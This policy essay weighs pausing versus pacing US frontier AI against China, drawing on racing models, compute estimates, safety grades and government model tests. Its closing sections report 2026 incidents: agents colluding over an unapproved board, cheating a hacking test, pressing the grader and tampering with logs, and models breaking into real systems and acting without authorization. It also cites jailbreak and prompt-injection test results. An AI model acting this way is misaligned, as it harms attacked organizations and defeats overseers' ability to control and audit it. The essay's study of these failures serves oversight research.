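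Anthropic also assumes that if Chinese models come close to American ones, China will put them to use faster. Ding's evidence suggests otherwise. Chinese businesses have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate, and he finds that China lags well behind the US in sharing technology between civilian industry and the military. If that holds for AI, the US would keep a practical advantage even if Chinese models caught up, and losing its lead in model capability would matter less than Anthropic fears.

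A reader commented on Ding's article that he was not taking seriously how much AI might improve on a short timeline, and that he dismissed recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI) almost in passing. Ding had discussed an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work, and Ding concluded that whole economies and armies would need much longer to adjust. But events since then have favored the reader. In September Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. Ding could still be right that armies and companies will be slow to absorb AI.

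Bauschard makes a similar complaint about Amodei's September essay, calling its claim about the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He also says Amodei contradicts himself by fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that China's AI will obey Beijing. That criticism is weaker, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that China might lose control and that the result would be dangerous even if it kept control. Amodei does, however, take for granted that American companies are "carefully preventing" the same loss of control.

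Ding and Bauschard are right about some premises and not others. Anthropic has solid evidence that the Chinese government uses AI for surveillance, especially in Xinjiang. It has much less evidence for the claims that matter most to a pause, that a lead of a few months can become permanent and that repression would spread from China to the rest of the world. Anthropic would also profit from restrictions on its Chinese competitors, which is a good reason to check its claims but doesn't make them false.

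### Slowing down while staying ahead

Someone can accept all of this and still want the US to slow down, as Amodei does. He told CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China", according to Shultz's *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (2026), and he has also become one of the best-known advocates of pacing.

His September essay gave two reasons for the change. One was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the system grading them. He feared that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months.

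Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly an employee's access, that companies in democracies agree on standards and limits on speed, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Companies would keep training new models throughout. He also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) covers the hostile Chinese response.

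In his second essay, from the end of November, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He wrote that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that people can build it safely. He still wanted to slow down, for instance by making companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much stronger model to improve the next one.

Six days later, on December 6, he wrote about the subject again on X, in a post quoted most fully in International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026). He wrote that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause unilaterally, but that they should join a global, verifiable pause that included China. He thought the chances of such a pause, particularly a lasting one, were "very low", "but we should try". He believed it could give safety researchers at least an extra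 year or two, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026).

This position is softer than the one in the November essay. A verified global pause would meet his objection about authoritarian states, though it would still delay the benefits of AI. His view of a pause with China as a holdout hasn't changed.

He considers a looser global slowdown realistic. In it, democracies regulate the pace of their own companies, while export controls, a crackdown on distillation and better security at AI companies slow China "enough that we can afford the pacing in democracies". China also slows itself a little, because AI threatens the Communist Party's hold on power, and the two sides agree on a few things, such as hotlines for incidents.

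With a six-month lead, the US can delay for only six months before China catches up. If Amodei wants an extra year or two for safety, China's progress would have to slow by another six to 18 months, and even then the US would only end up level. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for would be long enough for the delay, but each month of delay would reduce the lead available for deterrence. To gain a year for safety and still be a year ahead, the US would need a two-year lead.

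Under the plan, China would also have to negotiate with a country that is trying to hold it back. Anthropic thinks safety talks go best when the US has a large advantage. ChinAI argues the opposite, that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation, especially if inspectors later want to use the chips to verify an agreement. Beijing's reaction in September supports this view. But the White House also agreed on an incident hotline with China that month while export controls were in force, so restrictions do not rule out modest cooperation, though a verified pause would need far more trust than a hotline.

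Others who want the US to win reject any slowdown. President Trump responded to Amodei's September essay by posting that whoever wins AI, wins. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026), Leavy agrees, and sees two ways to win, which are to own the open-weight model that everyone else builds on or to reach superintelligence first. Leavy thinks Amodei's plan threatens both, and that China is already ahead on open-weight models, with three billion downloads of Qwen in six months. The objection about open-weight models is mostly about restrictions on releasing them, since a pause in frontier training would not stop American companies from publishing the weights of models they already have. The deeper disagreement is about superintelligence, because reaching it first is a victory only if the winner can control it, and Amodei doubts anyone will be able to without more time.

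Some of Amodei's critics want him to go further. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the US has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, but he finds Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the US is serious about a deal. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would have the US resume as slowly as it could without losing.

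## The case for spending the lead and then resuming

A position between the two views treats the American lead as time the US can spend. The US would pause development, spend most of that time on safety work and negotiating with China, and resume before it runs out.

If China keeps its pace, a six-month lead allows American companies to halt for six months before China catches up. If they work at half speed instead, the lead lasts a year. Either way, the next generation of American systems arrives six months late. If slower American progress also slows China to three quarters of its usual pace, the lead at half speed lasts two years. How long the lead lasts therefore depends heavily on how much China relies on American work. Since estimates of the lead could be off by about three months in either direction, a careful government would keep some of it in reserve.

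### Pause, negotiate, then resume slowly

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has worked out this position in the most detail. Lifland, one of its researchers, wants the US to pause and seek a deal with China. The US would resume only if China refused, and would then proceed slowly while working to slow China down. The group calls its preferred deal Plan A and the slow race Plan B. Lifland would also accept Plan S, a halt like the one in MIRI's draft treaty.

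Lifland's aim is based on absolute capability, since he wants nobody to build an existentially dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build one safely. But how slowly the US can go depends on how far along China is, so he also has to consider the relative lead. He combines the two because the lead is far too short to make AI safe, but may be long enough to reach a deal that could make it safe.

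Plan B is harder to reconcile with the group's other beliefs. In *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, the AI Futures Project does not expect humans to keep effective control if the race continues. It also doesn't expect the winner to have much of a lead, or to slow down unilaterally to reduce the risk. Plan B needs a leader that does slow down, and it is only worth having if that leader is more likely than China to keep control.

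*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that pacing at home would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. This is its reply to the worry that domestic pacing lets China win. Kokotajlo has also moved toward acting at home first. In *AI 2040* the deal with China comes before serious domestic regulation, but in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox he favored regulating at home and then inviting China to match it. *America First*, a Substack post, goes further. It argues that only one country can produce a frontier model and raises the question of whether the US could therefore pace AI alone.

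The slowing would come late, though, because Chinese companies would run short of American work to copy only once they had nearly caught up. An American pause would therefore do more to stop China from pulling far ahead than to stop it from catching up.

The choice of rules also affects the US lead. *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that limits on large training runs slow American companies, while limits on publishing research and sharing model weights slow foreign companies more than American ones. Rules on incident reporting or liability don't have to slow anyone.

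Lifland and colleagues propose four ways to pace American companies:

- Halt improvements temporarily, for example by making companies use all their computing power, or compute, to serve customers. They see this as a stopgap.
- Reserve perhaps 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for safety research that companies must publish. At most 5 percent would be left for secret work on better models.
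- Let companies use only older models to automate AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier.
- Have outside assessors enforce a limit on risk, such as less than a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month.

They consider the risk limit the best option in principle, but the hardest to carry out well. Their example limit is also loose, since a company that stayed just under it for a year would run a risk of about 11 percent.

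Pausing immediately may be a poor use of the lead. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, another Substack essay, argues that pauses do not maximize the time available in the most critical range of capabilities, and recommends adjustable limits on research compute instead. A month's pause uses up as much of the lead now as it would when AI is about to take over AI research, and safety researchers would probably learn more from the later systems. But nobody knows exactly when that moment will come, and by then Chinese companies may have stolen the lead or progress may be too fast for a government to react. The case for waiting is fairly good for safety research alone but weak for diplomacy, because a treaty takes a long time to negotiate.

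### How much delay each measure buys

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of its compute that a company may use to make AI more capable. The cap would cover experiments, data generation, training and any internal use of AI that supports these. Their illustrative company uses 64 percent of its compute this way and 19 percent to serve customers. Companies would log every job they run, classify each by whether it advances capabilities, and publish the totals after an independent auditor had checked them.

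They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration in which AI systems build better ones, by about a year. They call the estimate rough and have little confidence in any single detail of the proposal. They think a year is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, so governments should use it to establish a longer-lasting agreement.

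The waiting period Amodei supports would delay companies' use of a new model for AI research without limiting how much compute they spend on it. Lifland modeled a wait of the proposed 60 to 90 days, generously assuming that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. He also modeled two smaller measures: a 14-day wait, which Anthropic has said it will try, and a six-week delay to one pretraining run (the first and largest stage of training).

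| Measure | Main assumption | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to a pretraining run | Other research continues | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait | Applies throughout the acceleration | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 60–90 day wait | From January 2027, for every improvement | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
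| 60–90 day wait | Same | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 15 percent compute cap | From January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About 1 year |

Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions, and he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay. Even so, the estimated gain from six weeks without a training run is strikingly small, at less than three days. Researchers keep improving their methods during the delay, and the model they eventually train benefits.

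With a six-month lead, the US could delay for two months and still be ahead. If it delayed for a year and China kept its pace, China would reach an intelligence explosion six months before the US. The US can accept the compute cap only if China is further from an intelligence explosion than it is from today's American models. It might be, because an intelligence explosion would take an enormous amount of compute and China has much less than the US.

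### Compute as a second reserve

Parrack (2026) makes this argument in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organization Forethought. Parrack argues that the main US advantage is a multiyear lead in compute, about nine to one over China, and that its research lead of a few months matters much less. The proposal is to pace AI development while companies continue deploying AI, not to stop completely.

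The nine-to-one figure is plausible. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the US at 77 percent of compute capacity and China at 12, a ratio of about six and a half to one. Spending since then has been very uneven. Kyle Chan told the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party in written testimony that four American companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft) planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned to spend just over $53 billion across three years. Chan thought the US would have the decisive advantage if everything came down to compute and the race to human-level AI, which is far from certain.

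China can't easily make up for its compute gap with new techniques. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* explains that a new technique narrows the gap only if it helps companies with little compute much more than companies with a lot. A technique that helps both equally would leave a tenfold gap unchanged.

Companies do the research, so research speed should be compared between companies. Parrack puts a leading American company's compute at about 3.5 times that of its Chinese counterpart. More compute lets a company run more experiments and more AI researchers at once, but research speeds up by less than the increase in compute because many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Parrack estimates that if the two companies had equally capable AI, the American one would do research 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of 3.5.

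If the square-root rule holds more generally, the American company could match its rival's speed with about 29 percent of its compute. If it used about 57 percent, twice its rival's research compute, it would work 1.4 times as fast as its rival and its lead would grow. It could put the rest into safety and security.

The same rule gives a rough estimate of how much lead the 15 percent cap would use up. Suppose the Chinese company spends 64 percent of its compute on capabilities, like Larsen and Dean's illustrative company, and its American rival obeys the cap. The American company would have about 0.8 times as much compute for capabilities as the Chinese company and work about 0.9 times as fast. It would lose only a little over a month of lead in a year.

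That is a much smaller loss than the six-month lead alone suggested, but I would not rely on that estimate. If American companies did research nearly twice as fast, their lead should have grown, but in autumn 2026 it is about the same as its average from 2023 to 2025.

Chinese companies presumably made up the difference by copying and following a path others had already found. If American companies cut their research compute to China's level, Chinese companies would keep both advantages, and the American lead would shrink.

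Parrack's partial answer is that compute is worth more than the past suggests, because chips add research labor more directly as AI does more of the research. Parrack also accepts that the lead is nearly illusory if China can steal model weights and algorithmic secrets overnight, and wants companies to use the time gained by pacing to improve their security. Rushing has also set OpenAI back weeks to months through failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release, so a steadier pace might lose little time overall.

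Even if US and Chinese models were equally capable, the US could run about nine times as many AI workers, including several defenders for every Chinese attacker. Suppose China has one unit of compute, the US has nine, and each puts half a unit into research. The US then has 8.5 units left for deployment and China has 0.5, a 17-fold difference. This advantage in numbers matters for deterrence, though a better model may still find vulnerabilities that any number of weaker ones miss.

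Parrack considers three objections, and all of them are serious:

- **China might pool its compute when the US can't.** If five American companies split nine units evenly and China put its one unit into a single project, each American company would have only 1.8 times the project's compute. Under the 15 percent cap it would work about two thirds as fast and lose roughly four months of lead a year.
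- **Export controls might fail while the US is going slowly.** The American advantage in compute comes largely from chips that China can't freely buy, so this would remove the reserve that makes pacing affordable.
- **The US might lose its lead by accident.** If it thought it had six months, actually had three, and paused for four, it would resume a month behind. At 1.9 times China's speed it could draw level again in little more than a month. That is reassuring unless China crosses the danger threshold during that month, or has pooled its compute.

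The export-control objection looks the most important. Scott Alexander's 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* cites projections that the US would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Direct sales of advanced chips would cut the advantage to about two times. China's own factories threaten the US lead more slowly. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicted that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC would still be catching up in 2027 and 2028, and Alexander thought China would probably solve its chip shortage sometime in the 2030s.

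Alexander mainly argued that safety rules cost very little. He estimated that testing a model for dangerous abilities might cost a company $25 million, while training GPT-6 would probably cost $25 billion to $75 billion. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the total to about 1 percent of training costs, and he allowed another 1 percent for a future round of rules. That combined 2 percent would reduce a tenfold advantage in compute to about 9.8-fold.

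Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* replies that many of the proposed rules are vague and that regulation tends to expand once there is an apparatus to enforce it. It agrees that some safety measures could help the US, for instance by making industrial espionage harder. Alexander's estimate is reasonable for the laws he had in mind, which mostly required companies to publish safety policies, test their models and report dangers, but it can't support a pause or a strict cap. Cutting capability research from 64 to 15 percent of a company's compute removes more than three quarters of the compute for that research, and Alexander accepted that the worry about China would be relevant if rules were strong enough to slow American AI substantially.

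### The trouble with stopping and starting again

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, objects to the first step of Lifland's sequence. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), he calls it a "blunder" to halt AI progress and then resume it from a worse position.

In a reply to the LessWrong post *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, Leicht explained why the position would be worse. A pause would frighten the investors who pay for data centers, set developers back substantially, and divert some compute to other uses. But everyone would still know that advanced AI was feasible, so motivated groups would look for other ways to build it, perhaps ways designed to escape notice. The US might not be the first to take the new approach seriously, a government might lead the work instead of private companies, and the approach might depend less on the international chip supply chain that makes export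 controls possible.

This is a good argument against a long or open-ended pause. It is weaker against a halt of a few months in which companies keep selling access to existing models and investors expect a restart. Lifland's pause is in between, since it would last as long as the talks seemed worth continuing. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* also objects that Leicht treats a pause as a fresh draw from the possible ways AI could develop, when it is meant to buy time to improve the situation. Leicht conceded that this part of the original argument was underdeveloped.

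Leicht's political argument is harder to answer. The coalition that could pass a pause would include many people who dislike AI for ordinary reasons. They wouldn't need a treaty or verified export controls, and might well get a unilateral pause without either. The LessWrong post predicts that the national security establishment would block such a pause or turn it into an international one, but Leicht considers that prediction unreliable. A commenter noted that Senator Bernie Sanders' bill for a moratorium on data centers would ban exports of advanced AI chips to countries without comparable protections, so at least one popular proposal includes export controls.

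The same politics could disrupt the plan to resume. Spending the lead works only if a government restarts development on time, and a coalition that had fought for a halt might refuse to restart it because AI was still unsafe. That might be a good outcome on the absolute-capability view, but it would be a failure under Lifland's plan because the US would have paused beyond the limit it set itself.

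Leicht is much friendlier to pacing and thinks the "but China" argument will no longer stop American politicians from acting alone. He would combine limits on compute with safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, though he warns that companies could game the compute limits fairly easily. His objection therefore applies far more to pausing now than to pacing.

### What China would accept

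The deal, the middle step, matters most to the sequence. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue that China will not agree to a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. They conclude that the US must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the user alesziegler thinks China might accept an equal ceiling on capabilities but sees no reason for its leaders to accept a lower one, since they have watched their country catch up in many technologies since 1990.

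This rules out the deal a supporter of the relative-lead view would most like, one that slows both countries equally and preserves the American lead. Plan A avoids the problem by giving up the lead. In the scenario, the US and China reach an agreement in 2029, make AI research public, and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) wrote in their announcement of *AI 2040* that this delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They stressed that they were recommending the plan, not predicting it.

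Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* argues that China might agree because it shares many of the US's fears about AI and, since it is losing the race, would benefit from an enforced tie. Both countries would then raise a common ceiling on capabilities.

That reasoning is a problem for pausing before the talks. A tie is worth most to China while it is behind. After a six-month American halt, China might have drawn level, and the US would be offering it something it had already gained without conceding anything. If Beijing also knew that the US would resume once its lead ran out, it could prolong the talks while it caught up. The US would still have more compute, so China would have reason to fear a resumed race. Chips are therefore a better bargaining tool than the lead, because a pause doesn't use them up.

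Both governments also need a way to verify a deal. Under Plan A they would control the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move them to data centers that the other side's auditors could inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. But according to *Introducing Plan A*, the monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready. A full American pause would use up a six-month lead well before then, and even the year that a compute cap would provide might not be long enough.

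Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw an opening for narrower cooperation on the worst dangers. The think tank IFP recommends using the existing US-China dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare verification measures. That work can begin while American companies develop AI at full speed, so it doesn't use up any of the lead.

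## Whether the leader would build more safely than the holdout

The AI Futures Project's Plan B, like much of the case for staying ahead, makes sense only if an American company is more likely than a Chinese one to keep control of what it builds. This comparison doesn't matter to someone who thinks no developer can control a superintelligence. Everyone else needs to know whether being ahead makes a developer careful, and whether American developers are more careful than Chinese ones.

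### A model of racing teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its project has a 70 percent chance of success and otherwise ends in disaster for everyone.

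A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How much it values a rival's success depends on a parameter called enmity. At enmity 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at enmity 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own safety level.

If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the next team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 1, a lead of 0.5 gives a safety level of 0.5 and a 50 percent chance of disaster. Halving the lead raises that chance to 75 percent. If the leader were any more careful, a rival that took no precautions would overtake it.

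This formula expresses the safety-margin argument, and it counts against a pause that lets China catch up, since the danger is greatest when the top two teams are even. But the formula doesn't include nationality, so under it a Chinese company with a lead of 0.5 would be exactly as careful as an American one. The relevant lead is also the gap between the top two teams, both of which may be American.

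In the paper's formulas, when the maximum capability is 1, the chance of disaster averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have depends on how many teams there are, how hostile they are and what they know.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

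Extra teams make the race more dangerous in all three columns, and milder rivalry makes it safer. Ignorance also makes it safer, because a team that doesn't know where it stands has little reason to take risks. Extra teams reduce the danger in the exception Ding cited, where capability matters far more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

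The percentages depend on the maximum capability assumed, so they aren't forecasts. With a maximum of 1, dropping all precautions is worth as much as the difference between the best team and the worst, which makes every figure high. With a maximum of 3, the risk for two bitter rivals who know everything falls from 67 to 30 percent. If Alexander is right that ordinary safety rules add only about 2 percent to a company's costs, skipping them gains very little, and AI resembles the safer case. But near the danger threshold, precautions might mean months of delay, and skipping them would gain a lot.

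### Luck, information and the loser

In that model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. They call a race between two states decisive if a small advantage makes victory nearly certain. In their formula, a state whose score is 0.25 higher wins 56 percent of the time when decisiveness is 1, and 92 percent when it is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety is more likely to win the race.

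States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less and take more care, while states that learn they are close drop their precautions to win. Overall, public knowledge of capabilities makes the race safer unless the race is highly decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with two Cold War examples. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the US knew it was close behind and hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. The US also wrongly believed it was far behind in long-range missiles and rushed to build them. By 1961 it had 40, and the Soviet Union had four.

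Public leaderboards give the US and China a fair idea of where they stand, which is about six months apart. Knowing this is fairly reassuring if luck still decides who makes the next breakthrough, but alarming if a lead of a few months decides who wins. The people who most fear losing a small lead should therefore also expect the two countries to be at their most reckless.

A holdout that loses the race can still build the technology later and have its own accident. When Emery-Xu and colleagues change their model so that the loser's precautions also affect the risk, both states take fewer precautions, because each gets less of the benefit of its own care. Finishing first also protects the winner less.

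They also expect democracies to be more careful, since democracies try harder to limit casualties in war, but they build this into the model as an assumption. The model does imply that a democracy takes fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy, so even if Americans are more cautious by inclination, racing China would make them less so.

Other work is less clear about whether a longer lead is safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a state that is behind won't use a risky technology until it catches up, provided it is only moderately hostile or not very capable, which is a reason not to let it catch up. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, earlier work by Stafford and others found that a wider gap makes a race between bitter rivals more dangerous.

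In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader uses its margin to be more careful, because it gains nothing from winning by more. A real leader could use its lead in other ways, so the lead lowers the risk only if the leader gives up some of those uses to take precautions.

### Whether American companies spend their lead on caution

So far, the leading companies have mostly promised to be cautious only if others are. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached agreed danger thresholds. Anthropic now promises only to consider pausing, depending on what competitors are doing, and OpenAI's revised framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors. In the racing models, companies behave this way when they are close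 together.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also endorsed the option of a verified pause that includes China, but neither offered to go first. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April, which probably cost it sales, but holding back a finished model doesn't slow the training of the next one.

A lead therefore won't produce much caution if companies decide for themselves how to use it. A government could require them to use it for caution, for example through a pause or a compute cap.

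### What the safety grades measure

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to June 3, 2026. Scores run from 4 for an A to 1 for a D. A safety framework is a company's published account of the dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

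| Company | Country | Overall score | Grade for existential safety | Published safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | US | 2.01 | D | Yes |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | No |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | F | Yes |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | No |
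| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | No |

The American companies average 1.8 and the Chinese ones 0.7, a difference of about one letter grade. But the gap between Anthropic and xAI is twice as large, and xAI scored below two of the three Chinese companies. How safely the leader builds may therefore depend more on which American company it is than on whether it is American.

The existential safety grade is the most relevant to loss of control because it covers plans for controlling systems at least as capable as people. No company scored above a D+, and the reviewers called even the more constructive efforts "entirely inadequate". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) had found a clear divide between the top three companies and the rest. Since then, only Meta's grade has risen, while those of OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek have fallen.

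The index omits Moonshot, which makes the strongest Chinese models, so any comparison of leader and holdout based on it is badly incomplete. The institute chose companies partly from a leaderboard dated April 11, three months before Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out.

The index also rewards openness. Answering the institute's survey counts toward the grade, and four of the five American companies answered it, but only one of the three Chinese companies did. Endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe also counts. The institute acknowledges that it can't easily tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to take companies' official reports as true. It also couldn't assess how well the companies protect their model weights. That is a serious gap, because a careful American builder does little good if someone steals its model and runs it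 carelessly.

The frameworks are weaker than a column of "yes" entries suggests. They rarely set numerical thresholds, and OpenAI's leaders can overrule the company's safety advisory group.

Chinese companies rely more on government rules. The reviewers thought these companies' grades mostly reflected regulation rather than their own initiative, and described leaving everything to the government as "complete passivity". That is a fair criticism of the companies, but it doesn't show that the Chinese system is less safe. A company can't rewrite the law when a competitor catches up, the way four American companies have rewritten their voluntary frameworks.

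The law's scope is more of a problem. China's measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with regulators before a company offers the public a service that could sway opinion. They don't apply to models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public, and loss of control could easily begin with one of those. American companies also have legal duties under state laws such as California's SB 53, and the federal government can step in directly, as it did in June when the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release.

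### What the government tests measure

American testers have compared the two countries' models directly. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, reports on tests that used a common jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. Agents running on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those running on American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted. The announcement is hardly neutral, since it quotes the commerce secretary boasting that "American AI dominates", but political spin can't account for a gap that large.

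CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) was more favorable. The model refused most malicious hacking requests, with or without a jailbreak, and no publicly known hijacking attack worked on it. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models did, though much more often than American ones. It never refused requests to develop working attacks on software when they had no obviously malicious purpose. The results show that a Chinese developer can do much better than DeepSeek did, but they aren't evidence that DeepSeek improved, since Z.ai is a different company.

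CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, but tested the American models with the extra safeguards that their developers add for the public. Z.ai's service might have blocked more requests. The comparison is still reasonable for judging misuse, because anyone can download GLM-5.2 and remove its refusals. UK AISI and CAISI found a similar weakness in Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from carrying out offensive hacking.

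Much of the difference in misuse risk therefore comes from the decision to publish weights. Chinese companies could reverse that decision for future models, and American companies sometimes publish weights too. There are small signs of caution in China. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Two weeks is a short delay, though, and nobody can recall weights once people have copied them.

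None of these tests shows which country's developers are more likely to lose control of their AI. A model can refuse every request from a would-be terrorist and still deceive the company that trained it.

### The 2026 incidents

Anthropic and OpenAI have the two highest scores in the index, and both had serious failures of control in 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes what METR and the safety group Redwood Research learned about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Around 1,200 agents that should have been working separately used an unapproved message board. Within four hours they found a way to cheat on the hacking test they were taking, and they spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it. They also tried to tamper with logs that people would need to find out what had happened.

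On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organization's systems during an exercise. The models ran without the hacking safeguards that Anthropic adds before release. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment.

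By September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case. Anthropic concluded that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that the systems were real, though it found no attempt by the models to hide their actions. The configuration error can't fully explain this behavior. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also discusses a separate incident in which British government testers deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and it took a series of unauthorized actions online.

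These incidents support the view that no one is safe enough. The companies with the best grades failed to contain systems far weaker than a superintelligence, even during tests, when people are supposed to be watching.

They also lend some support to the view that the leaders at least detect and disclose their failures. Anthropic searched its own records and published the number of runs and incidents, so others can calculate a rate. OpenAI let outsiders investigate. But both companies detected their failures late. OpenAI's agents kept going for days, and Anthropic found its first three cases by reviewing old runs.

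The outside scrutiny also had limits. According to the full report, reposted by beSpacific (2026), three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. OpenAI could redact their findings, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Anthropic later agreed to give METR more time and access. The investigation would initially run for eight weeks, METR could see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees could share confidential information.

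Chinese companies have reported much less, but this may be because their models are less capable, they look less hard, or they keep quiet about what they find. They do disclose some incidents. The Future of Life Institute's index mentions an Alibaba case in which an AI agent acted without permission, and a reviewer thought the company had "properly addressed it". One case is too few to show how often such incidents happen in China.

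The leading American AI companies are probably better than Chinese companies at preventing misuse, mostly because they keep their best models' weights private. They also disclose more. There is no good evidence yet that they are better at keeping control of their models.

### What evidence would settle it

Incident records from both countries would help most. METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst of them, or at least review the company's own investigation. The Decoder reported that METR wants investigators to find out what motives drove the misbehavior and how training and deployment conditions produced those motives. METR has already documented dozens of further incidents across the major AI companies. A log from Moonshot or Z.ai would help this comparison more than another from OpenAI, if it gave the number of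 runs as well as the number of incidents.

Tests should compare models of equal capability, since the leader will run into each new kind of failure first. A Chinese model should therefore be compared with the American model it has just matched, not with the newest one. Testers would need to try each model through its developer's service and, where the weights are public, outside that service too. They would also have to look for deception and sabotage, which refusal rates don't capture. Beijing is unlikely to trust CAISI to run these tests, given the phrase "adversary AI" in the US announcement about DeepSeek, so both governments would have to accept the testers.

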